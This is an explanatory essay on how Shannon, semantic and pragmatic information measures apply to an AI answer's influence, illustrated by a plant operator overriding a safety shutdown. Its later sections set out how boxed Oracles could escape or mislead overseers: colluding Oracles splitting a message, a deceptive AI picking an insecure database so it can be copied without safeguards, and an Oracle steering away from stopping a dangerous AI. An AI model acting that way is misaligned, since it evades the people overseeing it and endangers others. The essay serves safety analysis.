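# Shannon, Semantic and Pragmatic Information as Measures of an AI Answer's Influence

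## What it means to measure an answer's influence

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures messages, in 1948. Its unit, the bit, is the amount of choice between two equally likely alternatives. The number of bits in a message depends on how probable the message was, not on what it means or what anyone does about it. Philosophers and engineers have since proposed other measures, such as semantic information for meaning and pragmatic information for the effect on a decision. All these measures bear on AI safety, because some researchers hope to make a powerful AI safe by having it only answer questions. Whether that would work depends on how much an answer can influence its reader, the person or machine that receives it and may act on it.

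Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" for a system that recommends actions but does not carry them out. His example, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* recounts, was Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. According to the definition quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool and an agent make the same calculation of which action would best serve some goal, but the tool then summarizes the calculation while the agent carries out the action. A person can read the tool's summary and carry out the action instead.

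In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct. They argued that this greatly reduces the system's affordances, its means of acting on the world, because each question has one correct probability and the system has no freedom to pick another. This argument limits what the AI can choose to output, but an honest estimate of 97 percent can still have large effects on what readers do. The follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), seems to accept this, since it treats releasing an answer as an action in its own right. A guardrail estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm compared with silence, and withholds the answer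 if the increase is too large.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems by their power to change their surroundings, with separate grades for systems that act through people. At every level of impact above observation, a system that needs a human intermediary scores exactly one grade below a system that acts physically. They offer the grades as heuristics, and the one-grade discount isn't based on data about how people treat advice. Armstrong and O'Rorke reply briefly to the whole idea in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), writing that even if a perfect box leaves an AI no other way to affect the world, "the AI can affect the world through its answers."

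Because "little influence" is vague, several authors have tried to quantify it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) compares the probabilities of various states of the world with and without the AI running, and takes the largest difference as the AI's impact. To allow for useful answers, one variant adds a second device that sends random messages. It compares a world in which the AI sent a certain message with a world in which the device happened to send the same one. The message's effect on its reader is the same in both worlds, so it cancels out. The measure therefore covers every route of influence except the answer itself, which the paper concedes "can still be very dangerous".

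In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest another measure, empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses, on a scale from 0 to 1. This does count the output, but channel capacity reflects how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about. An AI that can only answer "yes" or "no" therefore has a capacity of at most one bit per answer, whether the reader is solving a crossword or running a reactor. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) instead measures influence as departure from a default. In this model, a person follows the advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Measures of this kind need a baseline for comparison, and the result depends on whether that baseline is silence, a random message or the reader's own habits.

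### Weaver's three problems

The distinctions these proposals need are nearly as old as information theory. In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1949) explained Shannon's work to a wider audience and divided communication problems into three levels. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is how well the received meaning affects conduct in the desired way. If an investor telegraphs "sell" to a broker, the word may arrive garbled (A), the broker may think the investor meant one holding rather than all of them (B), or the broker may understand the order but decide to wait (C).

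Shannon worked only on the first level. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem," because the designer of a telegraph or telephone does not know which message a customer will choose and must build a system that works for all of them. The design depends on the set of possible messages and how often each occurs. Weaver's example is a source with only two messages, the word "Yes" and the full text of the King James Bible. The receiver already has the text of the Bible, so each message can be represented by one of two relay positions, and the line carries one bit whichever is sent.

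Weaver thought that conduct was the real test of communication. Understanding is hard to check by talk alone. If one speaker asks "Do you now understand me?" and the other replies "Certainly, I do", the second may simply have misunderstood the question. Weaver also argued that, if conduct is defined reasonably broadly, communication either affects it or has no discernible effect. Weinberger (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information*, goes further, arguing that the only definitive way to assess meaning at Level B is to quantify the changed conduct at Level C. That is a strong claim, since a reader can understand a warning perfectly and ignore it. But measuring influence is a narrower purpose, and the harm from an answer would show up in conduct.

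Weaver's Level C is about success in changing conduct in the "desired" way, and he admitted that "success" and "desired" get their meaning from value judgments. Someone who worries about an AI's influence wants to know how much it changes conduct, regardless of who, if anyone, desired the change. Weinberger similarly notes in a footnote that disinformation can be very effective at changing conduct, and that an effective message need not leave anybody better off.

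For a long time Level C had little theory. Weaver expected that Shannon's diagram would need only minor additions, such as a "semantic receiver" that decodes the message a second time to suit its audience, but he supplied no equations for them. The difficulty is probably the input such equations would need. Shannon's theory needs the statistics of the source and the channel, and a theory of effects also needs the reader's prior beliefs, what the reader would otherwise have done, and how the reader interprets words. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) attributes the gap to Shannon's assumption that the rules for encoding and decoding are known and fixed, which leaves open whether the receiver has reconstructed the intended meaning. Engineers now study the upper two levels as semantic and task-oriented communication,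 where they score a system on the task the receiver performs. Even so, in August 2026 Weinberger was still presenting a measure of a message's effect on decisions as filling a gap.

Shannon remarked in 1950 that a single concept of information could hardly account for all the possible applications of the field (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, 2005). The later measures still borrow heavily from his mathematics, and a handful of definitions will cover most of what they borrow.

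### The basic measures

The **surprisal** of a message with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. A message with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Shannon chose a logarithm partly so that amounts of information would add. Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, but the number of patterns they can show together is the square of the number one card can show. Taking the logarithm turns that squaring into a doubling.

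Surprisal always depends on a stated probability distribution. A colleague's "yes" carries 1 bit if they agree half the time, but only about 0.15 bits if they agree nine times in ten. Weaver considered it misleading to say that an individual message conveys any number of bits, since the concept of information applies to the whole situation of choice. His warning is fair, though the per-message figure is convenient and later authors use it freely.

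**Entropy** is the average surprisal over all the messages a source might send:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A choice between two equally likely messages has an entropy of 1 bit. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because the source is mostly predictable. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three conditions: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and it gives the same total when a choice is broken into stages. For example, a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of 1.46 bits. The same choice can be made in two stages, with a first choice between two equally likely outcomes (1 bit) and, half the time, a second choice with odds of two to one (0.92 bits). Since the second choice is needed only half the time, the total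 is 1 plus half of 0.92, which is again 1.46 bits. Shannon did not rely on this proof. He thought the definition was really justified by its consequences, for instance that a channel of capacity C bits per second can carry at most C/H symbols per second from a source with entropy H bits per symbol.

**Mutual information** is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

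I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a telegraph line carries 0s and 1s with equal frequency and flips one symbol in ten. Before a symbol arrives, the uncertainty about it is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.47 bits, since the received symbol is right with probability 0.9. The line therefore conveys 0.53 bits per symbol on average. Shannon proved that knowing one variable never increases the average uncertainty about another, but a particular message can leave a reader less sure than before.

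**Divergence**, in full Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions for the same thing. If q is a reader's prior (the probabilities before an answer) and p is the posterior (the probabilities after it), then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

When a reader moves from 1/2 to 3/4 on a yes-or-no question, the divergence is 0.19 bits. Moving from 3/4 back to 1/2 gives 0.21 bits, so the order matters. Weinberger interprets the divergence as the expected number of bits wasted per outcome, give or take rounding to whole symbols, when someone builds the shortest possible code on the assumption that q is right but p is right instead. The divergence is zero only when the reader's probabilities have not changed. Its maximum is the surprisal of the outcome the reader had thought least likely, so a reader who gave an outcome a probability of 1/8 and is now certain of it has moved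 3 bits.

Mutual information and average divergence are equal when the prior equals the average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each message comes. This holds for a reader who correctly anticipates the messages and their effects. Weinberger is more interested in readers whose prior is wrong, for whom the average divergence is larger.

The last piece is a theorem, the **data processing inequality**. Suppose X influences Y and Y influences Z, with no other path from X to Z. Then

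I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof adds up the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways. The total is what Y carries plus whatever Z adds once Y is known, and it is also what Z carries plus whatever Y adds once Z is known. Z adds nothing once Y is known, because it depends on X only through Y. What Y adds cannot be negative, so Z carries no more than Y. For example, if two of the noisy telegraph lines are connected end to end, a symbol arrives wrong 18 percent of the time, and the information per symbol drops from 0.53 bits to 0.32. Shannon's paper includes an early relative of the theorem, which shows that a finite-state device cannot put out more entropy per unit of time than it takes in.

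Processing can still make a message much more useful. Weinberger discusses an earlier author's example of a cash register that adds up the day's sales. The total holds no more Shannon information about the individual sales than a list of them does, and usually much less, but the shopkeeper wants the total and acts on it.

Weaver observed that limits at Level A also apply to Levels B and C. The data processing inequality makes this exact. If an answer carries one bit about its source, and the reader learns about that source in no other way, then the reader's conduct can carry at most one bit about it. This limits what an observer could infer about the source from the conduct, but it doesn't determine which conduct the bit leads to.

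### The operator and the alarm

Suppose an alarm has sounded at an industrial plant and an automatic shutdown is about to begin. The operator can override the shutdown, which is sensible if the alarm comes from a faulty sensor and dangerous if the alarm is real. The operator asks an AI whether the sensor is faulty. The AI can answer only "yes" or "no", and gives each answer half the time.

The baseline is the probability that the operator would override the shutdown with no answer from the AI, which is 1/1024. After "yes" the probability rises to 0.9, and after "no" it stays at 1/1024. The figures are illustrative, and 1024 is 2¹⁰, which keeps the logarithms simple. They describe how likely the operator is to act, not what the operator believes or whether the AI is right. An operator who foresaw both answers and their effects would already expect to override a little under half the time,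 so the 1/1024 prior is wrong in Weinberger's sense.

By Shannon's measure, "yes" carries one bit, the same as the result of a coin toss. By the data processing inequality, someone who learns only whether the operator overrode the safety shutdown gains at most one bit about which answer the AI gave. Yet an operator who reads "yes" will probably override the shutdown, whereas without an answer they would do so in about one in a thousand such alarms. The answer makes a rare and dangerous act roughly nine hundred times as likely, and limiting the AI to one bit per answer would not have blocked it.

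## How many bits a single answer contains

In the plant example, "yes" carried one bit because the AI gave each of its two answers half the time. Entropy belongs to a source and mutual information to a pair of variables, so a single answer has a number of bits only relative to the distribution it came from. For this reason, Weaver objected to counting the bits of an individual message. However, Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, consider it valid to give a single outcome its own value, as long as the probabilities in the formula describe all the possible outcomes.

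Suppose the plant changes its procedure. The operator now submits a request to override the shutdown, and the AI replies with one word, "Approve" or "Reject". Here are four defensible counts for the reply "Approve":

| Whose distribution | Probability of "Approve" | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A storage system that treats all patterns of seven 8-bit characters as equally likely | 1 in 2⁵⁶ | 56 |
| A model that samples each of the two words half the time | 1/2 | 1 |
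| A model with deterministic decoding, for someone who knows the prompt | 1 | 0 |
| A reader who thought approval very unlikely | 1/1,000 | about 10 |

The 56 bits measure storage. In *Information*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, So8res (2016) calls this quantity "data" and uses "information" for what an observer learns. An object that holds n bits of data can give an observer any amount of information, from zero bits upward, because there is no limit to how improbable the observer may have thought the message. But an observer can consistently expect at most n bits. The storage count also depends on the encoding. An encoding limited to the 26 letters would need about 33 bits for "Approve", and one that stored a position in a list of two words would need one bit.

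A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calculates the probability of a whole answer as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The answer's surprisal in bits, under the model's own probabilities, is therefore the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Long answers usually have many more bits than short ones, whether or not the reader learns more from them.

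These probabilities also depend on how the developer runs the model. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the model picks a token. If a model favors "Approve" over "Reject" by nine to one at the standard temperature of 1, and each word is a single token, "Approve" has 0.15 bits. With the same weights and prompt, the odds fall to three to one at a temperature of 2 and the word has 0.42 bits, while at 0.5 the odds rise to 81 to one and it has 0.02 bits.

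With deterministic decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so anyone who has the model and the prompt can work out the answer in advance, and the answer has zero bits for them. The answer can still carry information about the request to someone who hasn't seen it. An AI that deterministically approves the sound half of all requests and rejects the rest conveys one bit about which half a request belongs to, since H(answer) is 1 and H(answer|request) is 0. An AI that decides by tossing a fair coin conveys nothing about the request, but its answers also have an entropy of one bit, so an observer who sees only the answers can't use entropy to tell the two AIs apart.

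The reader's count seems the most relevant of the four to influence, because the operator has neither the model's weights nor the time to run them. But it measures the surprisal of the *answer*, which can differ greatly from the surprisal of the *action*. The 1/1024 in the earlier version of the example was the probability of an action. An operator who finds "Approve" very surprising might conclude that the AI has malfunctioned and ignore it. Seven random letters would be even more surprising, at about 33 bits for a reader who expected any string of seven letters equally, but the operator would probably just report a fault to maintenance.

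### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a text without using probabilities. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the text and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. The word "Approve" repeated a thousand times takes up 56,000 bits of storage, but a short program can print it using only the word, the number 1,000 and an instruction to loop. Most random texts of the same length can't be shortened much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so some strings can't be shortened, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

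The length of the shortest program for a text depends on the machine that runs it, called the reference machine. On most machines, the shortest program for a single "Approve" is probably just the word itself plus an instruction to print it. But a machine could be designed to print "Approve" when its program is the single digit 1, and to run any program that begins with 0 by dropping the 0 and running the rest as usual. On this machine, "Approve" has a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of every other text rises by at most one bit.

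A result called the invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V (machines that can run every program) there is a constant c such that, for every text x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses a program that makes U imitate V. Putting that program in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U. The constant c is the length of the imitation program, so it doesn't depend on x. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a book-length text, but for a seven-letter answer it can be far larger than the quantity being measured, so the Kolmogorov complexity of "Approve" is close to meaningless unless one specifies the machine.

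No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. If one could, a slightly longer program could search for the first text with a complexity above a billion bits and print it. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, but by definition no program that short can print the text. In practice, people compress a text and use the compressed length plus the length of the decompressor as an upper limit.

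Kolmogorov complexity also has a conditional form, the length of the shortest program that prints a text when given other data that don't count toward that length. If those data are a deterministic model's weights and the prompt, a short program that runs the model on the prompt can print the answer, even one of 10,000 words. This agrees with the zero bits in the table because, for texts drawn from a computable distribution, the average Kolmogorov complexity equals the entropy up to a constant that depends on the distribution. So although the definition uses no probabilities, the result depends on the choice of machine and background data, much as entropy depends on the choice of distribution.

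### Two ways to divide mutual information

Mutual information is an average over answers, so another approach is to work out how much each answer contributes to that average. Neuroscientists needed this to measure how much a single response of a nerve cell reveals about what the animal saw. The average can be divided up in more than one way, and *How to measure the information gained from one symbol* (DeWeese and Meister, 1999) compares two. For an answer that moves a reader from a prior q to a posterior p, these are the divergence D(p‖q) and the entropy difference H(q) − H(p).

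The divergence was the usual choice. DeWeese and Meister objected that it isn't additive, because the amounts from successive observations don't sum to the amount from all of them together. They proposed an alternative and proved that it is the only additive measure. Bezzi (2006), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, identifies that alternative as the entropy difference and notes that the divergence is the only candidate that can never be negative.

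Take a reader who is 90 percent confident that the sensor is faulty, and whose confidence drops to 50 percent after an answer. The divergence is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.737 bits

The answer raised the reader's entropy from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, so its information measured by entropy difference is −0.531 bits. The other measure gives a substantial positive amount.

The divergence and the entropy difference are both correct ways to divide the same average among the answers. Suppose this answer comes one time in five, and the rest of the time another answer makes the reader certain the sensor is faulty. These proportions make the reader's 90 percent prior correct. The answer that makes the reader certain has a divergence of 0.152 bits and an entropy difference of 0.469 bits. Weighted by one fifth and four fifths, the divergences and the entropy differences both average 0.269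 bits, which is the mutual information between the answer and the state of the sensor.

A second message that restores the reader's confidence to 90 percent shows what additivity means here. The two entropy differences, −0.531 and +0.531 bits, sum to zero, as they should for a reader who ends up where they began. The two divergences, 0.737 and 0.531 bits, sum to 1.268 bits, even though the divergence between the reader's first and last beliefs is zero. This is a reason to prefer the entropy difference for keeping a running total over a long conversation.

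But the entropy difference has a serious drawback as a measure of influence. If an answer takes the reader from 90 percent confident that the sensor is faulty to 90 percent confident that it is working, the entropy difference is zero because the reader is as certain as before, while the divergence is 2.54 bits. An operator would very likely act differently after such a reversal, so a measure of influence should not be zero. The divergence, called Bayesian surprise when q and p are a reader's beliefs, therefore seems the better choice, even though it doesn't add up over a conversation.

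Bezzi gives a biological example of the same problem. As a rat runs along a track, a cell in its brain fires only in one stretch. Intuitively, the cell is most informative about that stretch, and the divergence is highest there. But the entropy difference can be lowest there, and even negative, because the cell's firing rate varies in that stretch, while everywhere else the cell is predictably silent.

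There is no neutral way to settle on one number. Bezzi points out that any weighted average of the two measures also averages to the mutual information, and an equal mix would give the shaken reader's answer 0.10 bits. Bezzi concludes that the right measure depends on what you want to study. For instance, Williams and Beer (2010) built on the divergence in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* because they wanted to split information into parts that are never negative.

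### Counting meanings instead of strings

So far "Approve" has been one of two possible strings. A model that writes freely might also reply "Approved." or "Yes, go ahead with the override", and these count as different outcomes when entropy is computed over strings. Semantic entropy is computed over groups of answers that share a meaning. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues, including Kuhn, developed the best-known version in 2024.

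The method has three steps. The researchers sample several answers to the same prompt, ten in most of their experiments. They then put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which they check with a language model. Finally they add up the probabilities within each group c and take the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x)

If the probabilities are unavailable, one can use the share of samples in each group instead. Suppose the AI at the plant produces "Approve" four times in ten, "Approved." three times, "Yes, go ahead with the override" once and "Reject" twice. The entropy over the strings is 1.85 bits. Three of the four strings mean the same thing, so the groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. For a single answer, the string "Approve" has a surprisal of 1.32 bits, and its meaning has a surprisal of 0.32 bits.

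Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, which they call confabulations. If a model makes something up, it will probably make up something different next time, so the semantic entropy will be high. They tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over strings scored 0.691. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and later work has focused on the method's weak points.

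One of these is the judgment that two answers mean the same thing. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and only "1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that this step is the main bottleneck. Standard entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. General-purpose sentence encoders had the opposite problem, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare only the fact the question asks for. It improved existing methods in 120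 of 126 settings, and the best variant reached an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method.

Sampling also introduces error, since ten samples can easily miss a rare meaning. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the usual approximations underestimate semantic entropy.

A better encoder or more samples won't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make it central to their argument that semantic entropy and related methods measure a model's consistency, not its correctness. They also found that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. They compared the tenth of questions that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the tenth picked by a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. Of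 all the questions on either list, only 8 percent were on both.

Semantic entropy is also incomplete as a measure of influence because its formula does not include the reader. If an AI approved every override, however it worded the approvals, its semantic entropy would be zero, but an operator who had been 99.9 percent confident of a refusal would still receive about ten bits from an approval.

### What both sides already share

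The meaning of a short answer depends on the question. Farquhar and colleagues had to include the question when they tested for entailment, because "Paris" is not a statement by itself and entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?"

In a famous anecdote, Victor Hugo, on vacation after handing in *Les Misérables*, asked his publisher how the book was doing by sending a letter that said only "?". The publisher's whole reply was "!", meaning that it was a success. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) tells the story and calls it apocryphal, which it almost certainly is. On a mailing list about American English, John Baker quoted an 1854 version in which an American merchant writes "?" to a London agent and gets back "0", for no news. O'Toole (2013), in *? !*, found a similar joke in a Massachusetts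 newspaper from August 1851, more than ten years before *Les Misérables* came out.

The exchange works as an illustration even if it never took place. Each letter contains one character, or 8 bits of storage. If Hugo thought "!" and "0" equally likely, the reply gave him one bit. He could interpret it because both men already knew that the book had just appeared, that Hugo would be anxious about it, and what an exclamation mark conveys. A postal clerk who opened both letters would have seen the same characters but learned nothing about the novel. Weinberger's model allows for this by letting a message interact with data the receiver has already stored, though he considers only the simple case where those data stay the same for every message.

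At the plant, the shared background is the operator's request. If the request is to override one shutdown, "Approve" authorizes one override. If the request is to disable every automatic shutdown until further notice, "Approve" authorizes that instead. If the AI approves half of each kind of request, its answer carries one bit in both cases. A rule that allows the AI only two replies limits the entropy of the reply, but it doesn't limit what the operator can ask the AI to approve.

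## What a limit on the number of possible answers guarantees

One way to limit an AI's influence is to limit how many different answers it can give. AI safety researchers call an AI confined to answering questions an Oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a version of the paper on Oracles quoted earlier, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a "low-bandwidth Oracle" that picks its answer from a fixed list, which in the most extreme version contains only "yes" and "no". They deliberately assume the worst about the AI: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets the highest possible reward for escaping its confinement, and that at least one message would eventually get it released. Such an AI would always send that message if it could, so the designers make sure that no answer on the list could lead to an escape.

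The safety of this design comes from checking that every answer on the list is harmless, whether the list has two answers or a million. A low bit count helps only because it makes the checking feasible. At one minute per answer, it would take two minutes to check "yes" and "no", about 17 hours to check 1,024 answers, and more than a hundred billion years to check every message that fits in the 56 bits of "Approve".

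For questions that need freer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Nobody checks the individual answers in this version, so safety depends on the estimate. When answers are checked, the checkers also have to look for the right kind of danger. Armstrong and O'Rourke worry about answers that free the AI, and a "yes" is very unlikely to do that. The operator's "yes" would pass a check for such answers, because it leads to an overridden safety shutdown while the AI stays in its box.

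The design also confines the AI's reward to a single question. An AI that cared about later questions could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Two AIs could do the same. Suppose the designers trust any 5-bit message, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and a second Oracle for the rest. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 possible combinations. One of them could be the message that frees both AIs. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider this safe only if the designers can verify the first half, and settle its reward, before they ask for the second.

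### Answers that make themselves true

Even an answer from a checked list can bring about what it predicts. If an Oracle names the stock that will do best next week, investors may buy it and push up its price. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) treats this effect, called performativity, as a fundamental problem with the idea of an Oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where the AI can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. They recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the AI had said nothing, and include a blank answer in the list to allow this comparison.

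In a simulation for a different Oracle design, a company's profit is 70 percent of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction makes 7.8 if the AI predicts 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would come exactly true, so an AI that has to be accurate has only one possible answer.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) considers questions that have several self-fulfilling answers. Suppose a founder asks an Oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the Oracle says 10 percent, investment and effort fall, and 10 percent turns out to be right. If it says 90 percent, they rise, and 90 percent turns out to be right. Both answers are accurate and neither would look dangerous on a list of possible answers, but the AI largely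 determines the startup's chances by choosing between them. Heitzig argues that people consult an Oracle to be influenced by it, and therefore proposes removing the AI's choice while keeping the influence. The AI would report a range of probabilities determined by a rule set in advance.

### The ceiling

The number of answers does guarantee something even if nobody checks the list, but the guarantee is relative to answers picked at random. Suppose there are n = 2ᵏ allowed answers, and let pᵢ be the probability of some event, such as an accident, if the reader receives answer i. If a random device picks every answer equally often, the probability of the event is the average

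p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

The most an AI can do to bring about the event is to pick the answer with the largest pᵢ. No single pᵢ can be larger than the sum of them all, and the sum is n times the average. Therefore

P(event under the AI's answer) ≤ 2ᵏ · p̄

If there are 1,024 possible answers and their average risk is one in a million, the AI can raise the risk to at most about one in a thousand by choosing among them. It can reach that limit only if every other answer carries no risk.

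The inequality holds even if the AI picks its answer using information its designers lack, such as the true state of the plant. It holds in each possible state, so it also holds on average over the states. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) contains a version of this result for repeated analyses of the same data. Suppose a first analysis can report any of n results, and for each result fixed in advance, the follow-up analysis has at most a β chance of going wrong. In practice the first result depends on the data, which can raise that chance, but to no more than nβ. The factors multiply over successive results, so three answers of 10 bits each allow a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

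The largest-ratio divergence is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which any outcome's probability rises above its value under the random-answer baseline. For an AI with k bits of choice, this divergence is at most k bits.

The ceiling applies to good outcomes too. If random answers would lead to a cure one time in a million, an AI with 1,024 answers can't produce a cure more than about one time in a thousand. But if exactly one of 1,024 drugs works, a random pick succeeds one time in 1,024, and the ceiling allows an AI to find the right drug every time. If exactly one of the drugs is poisonous, the ceiling also allows an AI to pick that one every time.

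### Applying it to the operator

When the AI can say only "yes" or "no" to the operator, k is 1. A random answer leads to an override with probability (0.9 + 1/1024)/2, or about 0.45. Doubling this gives a ceiling of about 0.90, which is no lower than the probability after a "yes". The guarantee holds but gives no protection, because random answers would already be dangerous.

The plant's managers would probably want to compare the AI with having no AI. The inequality doesn't cover that comparison, because it doesn't include the probability of an override when the AI is silent. A "yes" raises that probability roughly nine-hundredfold, which comes to 9.8 bits, even though the AI has only one bit of choice.

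Adding a blank answer to the list lowers the average to about 0.30, but the ceiling is still about 0.90 because there are now three answers. Harmless answers always lower the average without protecting anyone. If the list contained "yes" and 1,023 answers that never led to an override, an answer picked at random would cause an override less than once in a thousand times, but the AI could still say "yes".

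Random answers have nearly the same effect as silence when most of them are gibberish. If the AI could send any seven letters, nearly all of its possible messages would just make the operator report a fault. But there are about eight billion such messages, and multiplying by that number puts the ceiling far above 1.

An AI can also do harm by making a good outcome less likely, and the inequality sets no lower limit on that outcome's probability. A reader commenting on *Contest*, a 2019 call for safe and useful questions to put to Oracles, imagined an Oracle that recommends one of several courses of action, one of which would stop a dangerous AI from arising. If the Oracle expected that AI to reward it, it would recommend something else. With 16 courses of action, a random recommendation would stop the dangerous AI one time in 16. The Oracle could reduce that chance to zero with a recommendation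 that looks ordinary.

### Proposals that rely on random answers

Several proposals on internet forums assume that a typical answer is harmless, and try to stop the AI from picking an unusual one. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a post from 2010, compares the AI to a hostile genie in a bottle. A filter reports only whether the genie has solved a stated problem, and always after a fixed time, so that the genie can't send signals through the timing. According to the post, one bit is safer than a long message because "you can explicitly consider everything the genie can do", which is the same argument made earlier for a short list.

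The owner can still build a long solution one bit at a time. To find a mathematical proof, the owner asks a series of genies whether there is a proof of a certain length, then whether there is one that begins with 0, and so on for each further digit. If every genie answers honestly for fear of punishment, no genie can influence which proof comes out. The owner gets a generic solution, which is still dangerous if nearly all solutions are dangerous. Commenters objected that the genies might cooperate, for instance by withholding every proof except one that hides a harmful message. The post's author later conceded that the scheme doesn't work.

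*How to safely use an optimizer* makes the random choice explicit. The user wants any satisfactory answer, and assumes that only a tiny minority of satisfactory answers are dangerous. A randomly chosen rule excludes most possible answers, and the AI must find a satisfactory one among the rest. Suppose there are a trillion satisfactory answers, of which a thousand are dangerous, and the rule keeps one answer in a billion. About a thousand satisfactory answers remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most one in a million. The 2ᵏ inequality gives the same figure, since the average risk is one in a billion and the AI has about 10 bits of choice.

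It isn't clear how a user would know how strict to make the rule. If no answer came back, the user might be tempted to relax the rule, and a deceptive AI could wait until a dangerous answer was allowed. As one commenter pointed out, the AI also has one bit of influence per question by choosing whether to answer.

Another commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer*, the writer Gwern, rejected the assumption that dangerous answers are rare. In Gwern's example, a user asks an AI for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan has to include a database. The AI can choose between two respectable databases, but one comes with a default password that users often forget to change. If they forget, outsiders can copy the AI from the exposed backups and run it without safeguards. An AI that aimed for this outcome could make it nearly certain with a single binary choice that goes unnoticed.

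One reply was that Gwern had given the AI an important bit to choose, whereas the random rule only lets it choose between whichever complete plans survive. This is true, but the random rule helps only if dangerous plans are rare. If half of all satisfactory plans use the insecure database and two plans survive, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 75 percent. With ten survivors, the chance is 99.9 percent. But if only one satisfactory plan in a billion used it, the chance with two survivors would be about two in a billion.

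The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often an ordinary answer is dangerous, which probably depends on the task. Gwern's view seems more plausible for large, software-heavy plans, and the post's assumption for formal proofs. The post's author accepted that the method is unsuitable for goals where a large share of the satisfactory answers involve releasing the AI.

Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar rarity in their safety argument, but they count possible predictors instead of possible answers. The harm "should not be something achievable by chance", meaning that only a tiny fraction of the predictors that training might produce would cause it. Their result covers harms that require many coordinated errors, so it does not cover a case where one wrong "yes" is enough for the operator to override a shutdown.

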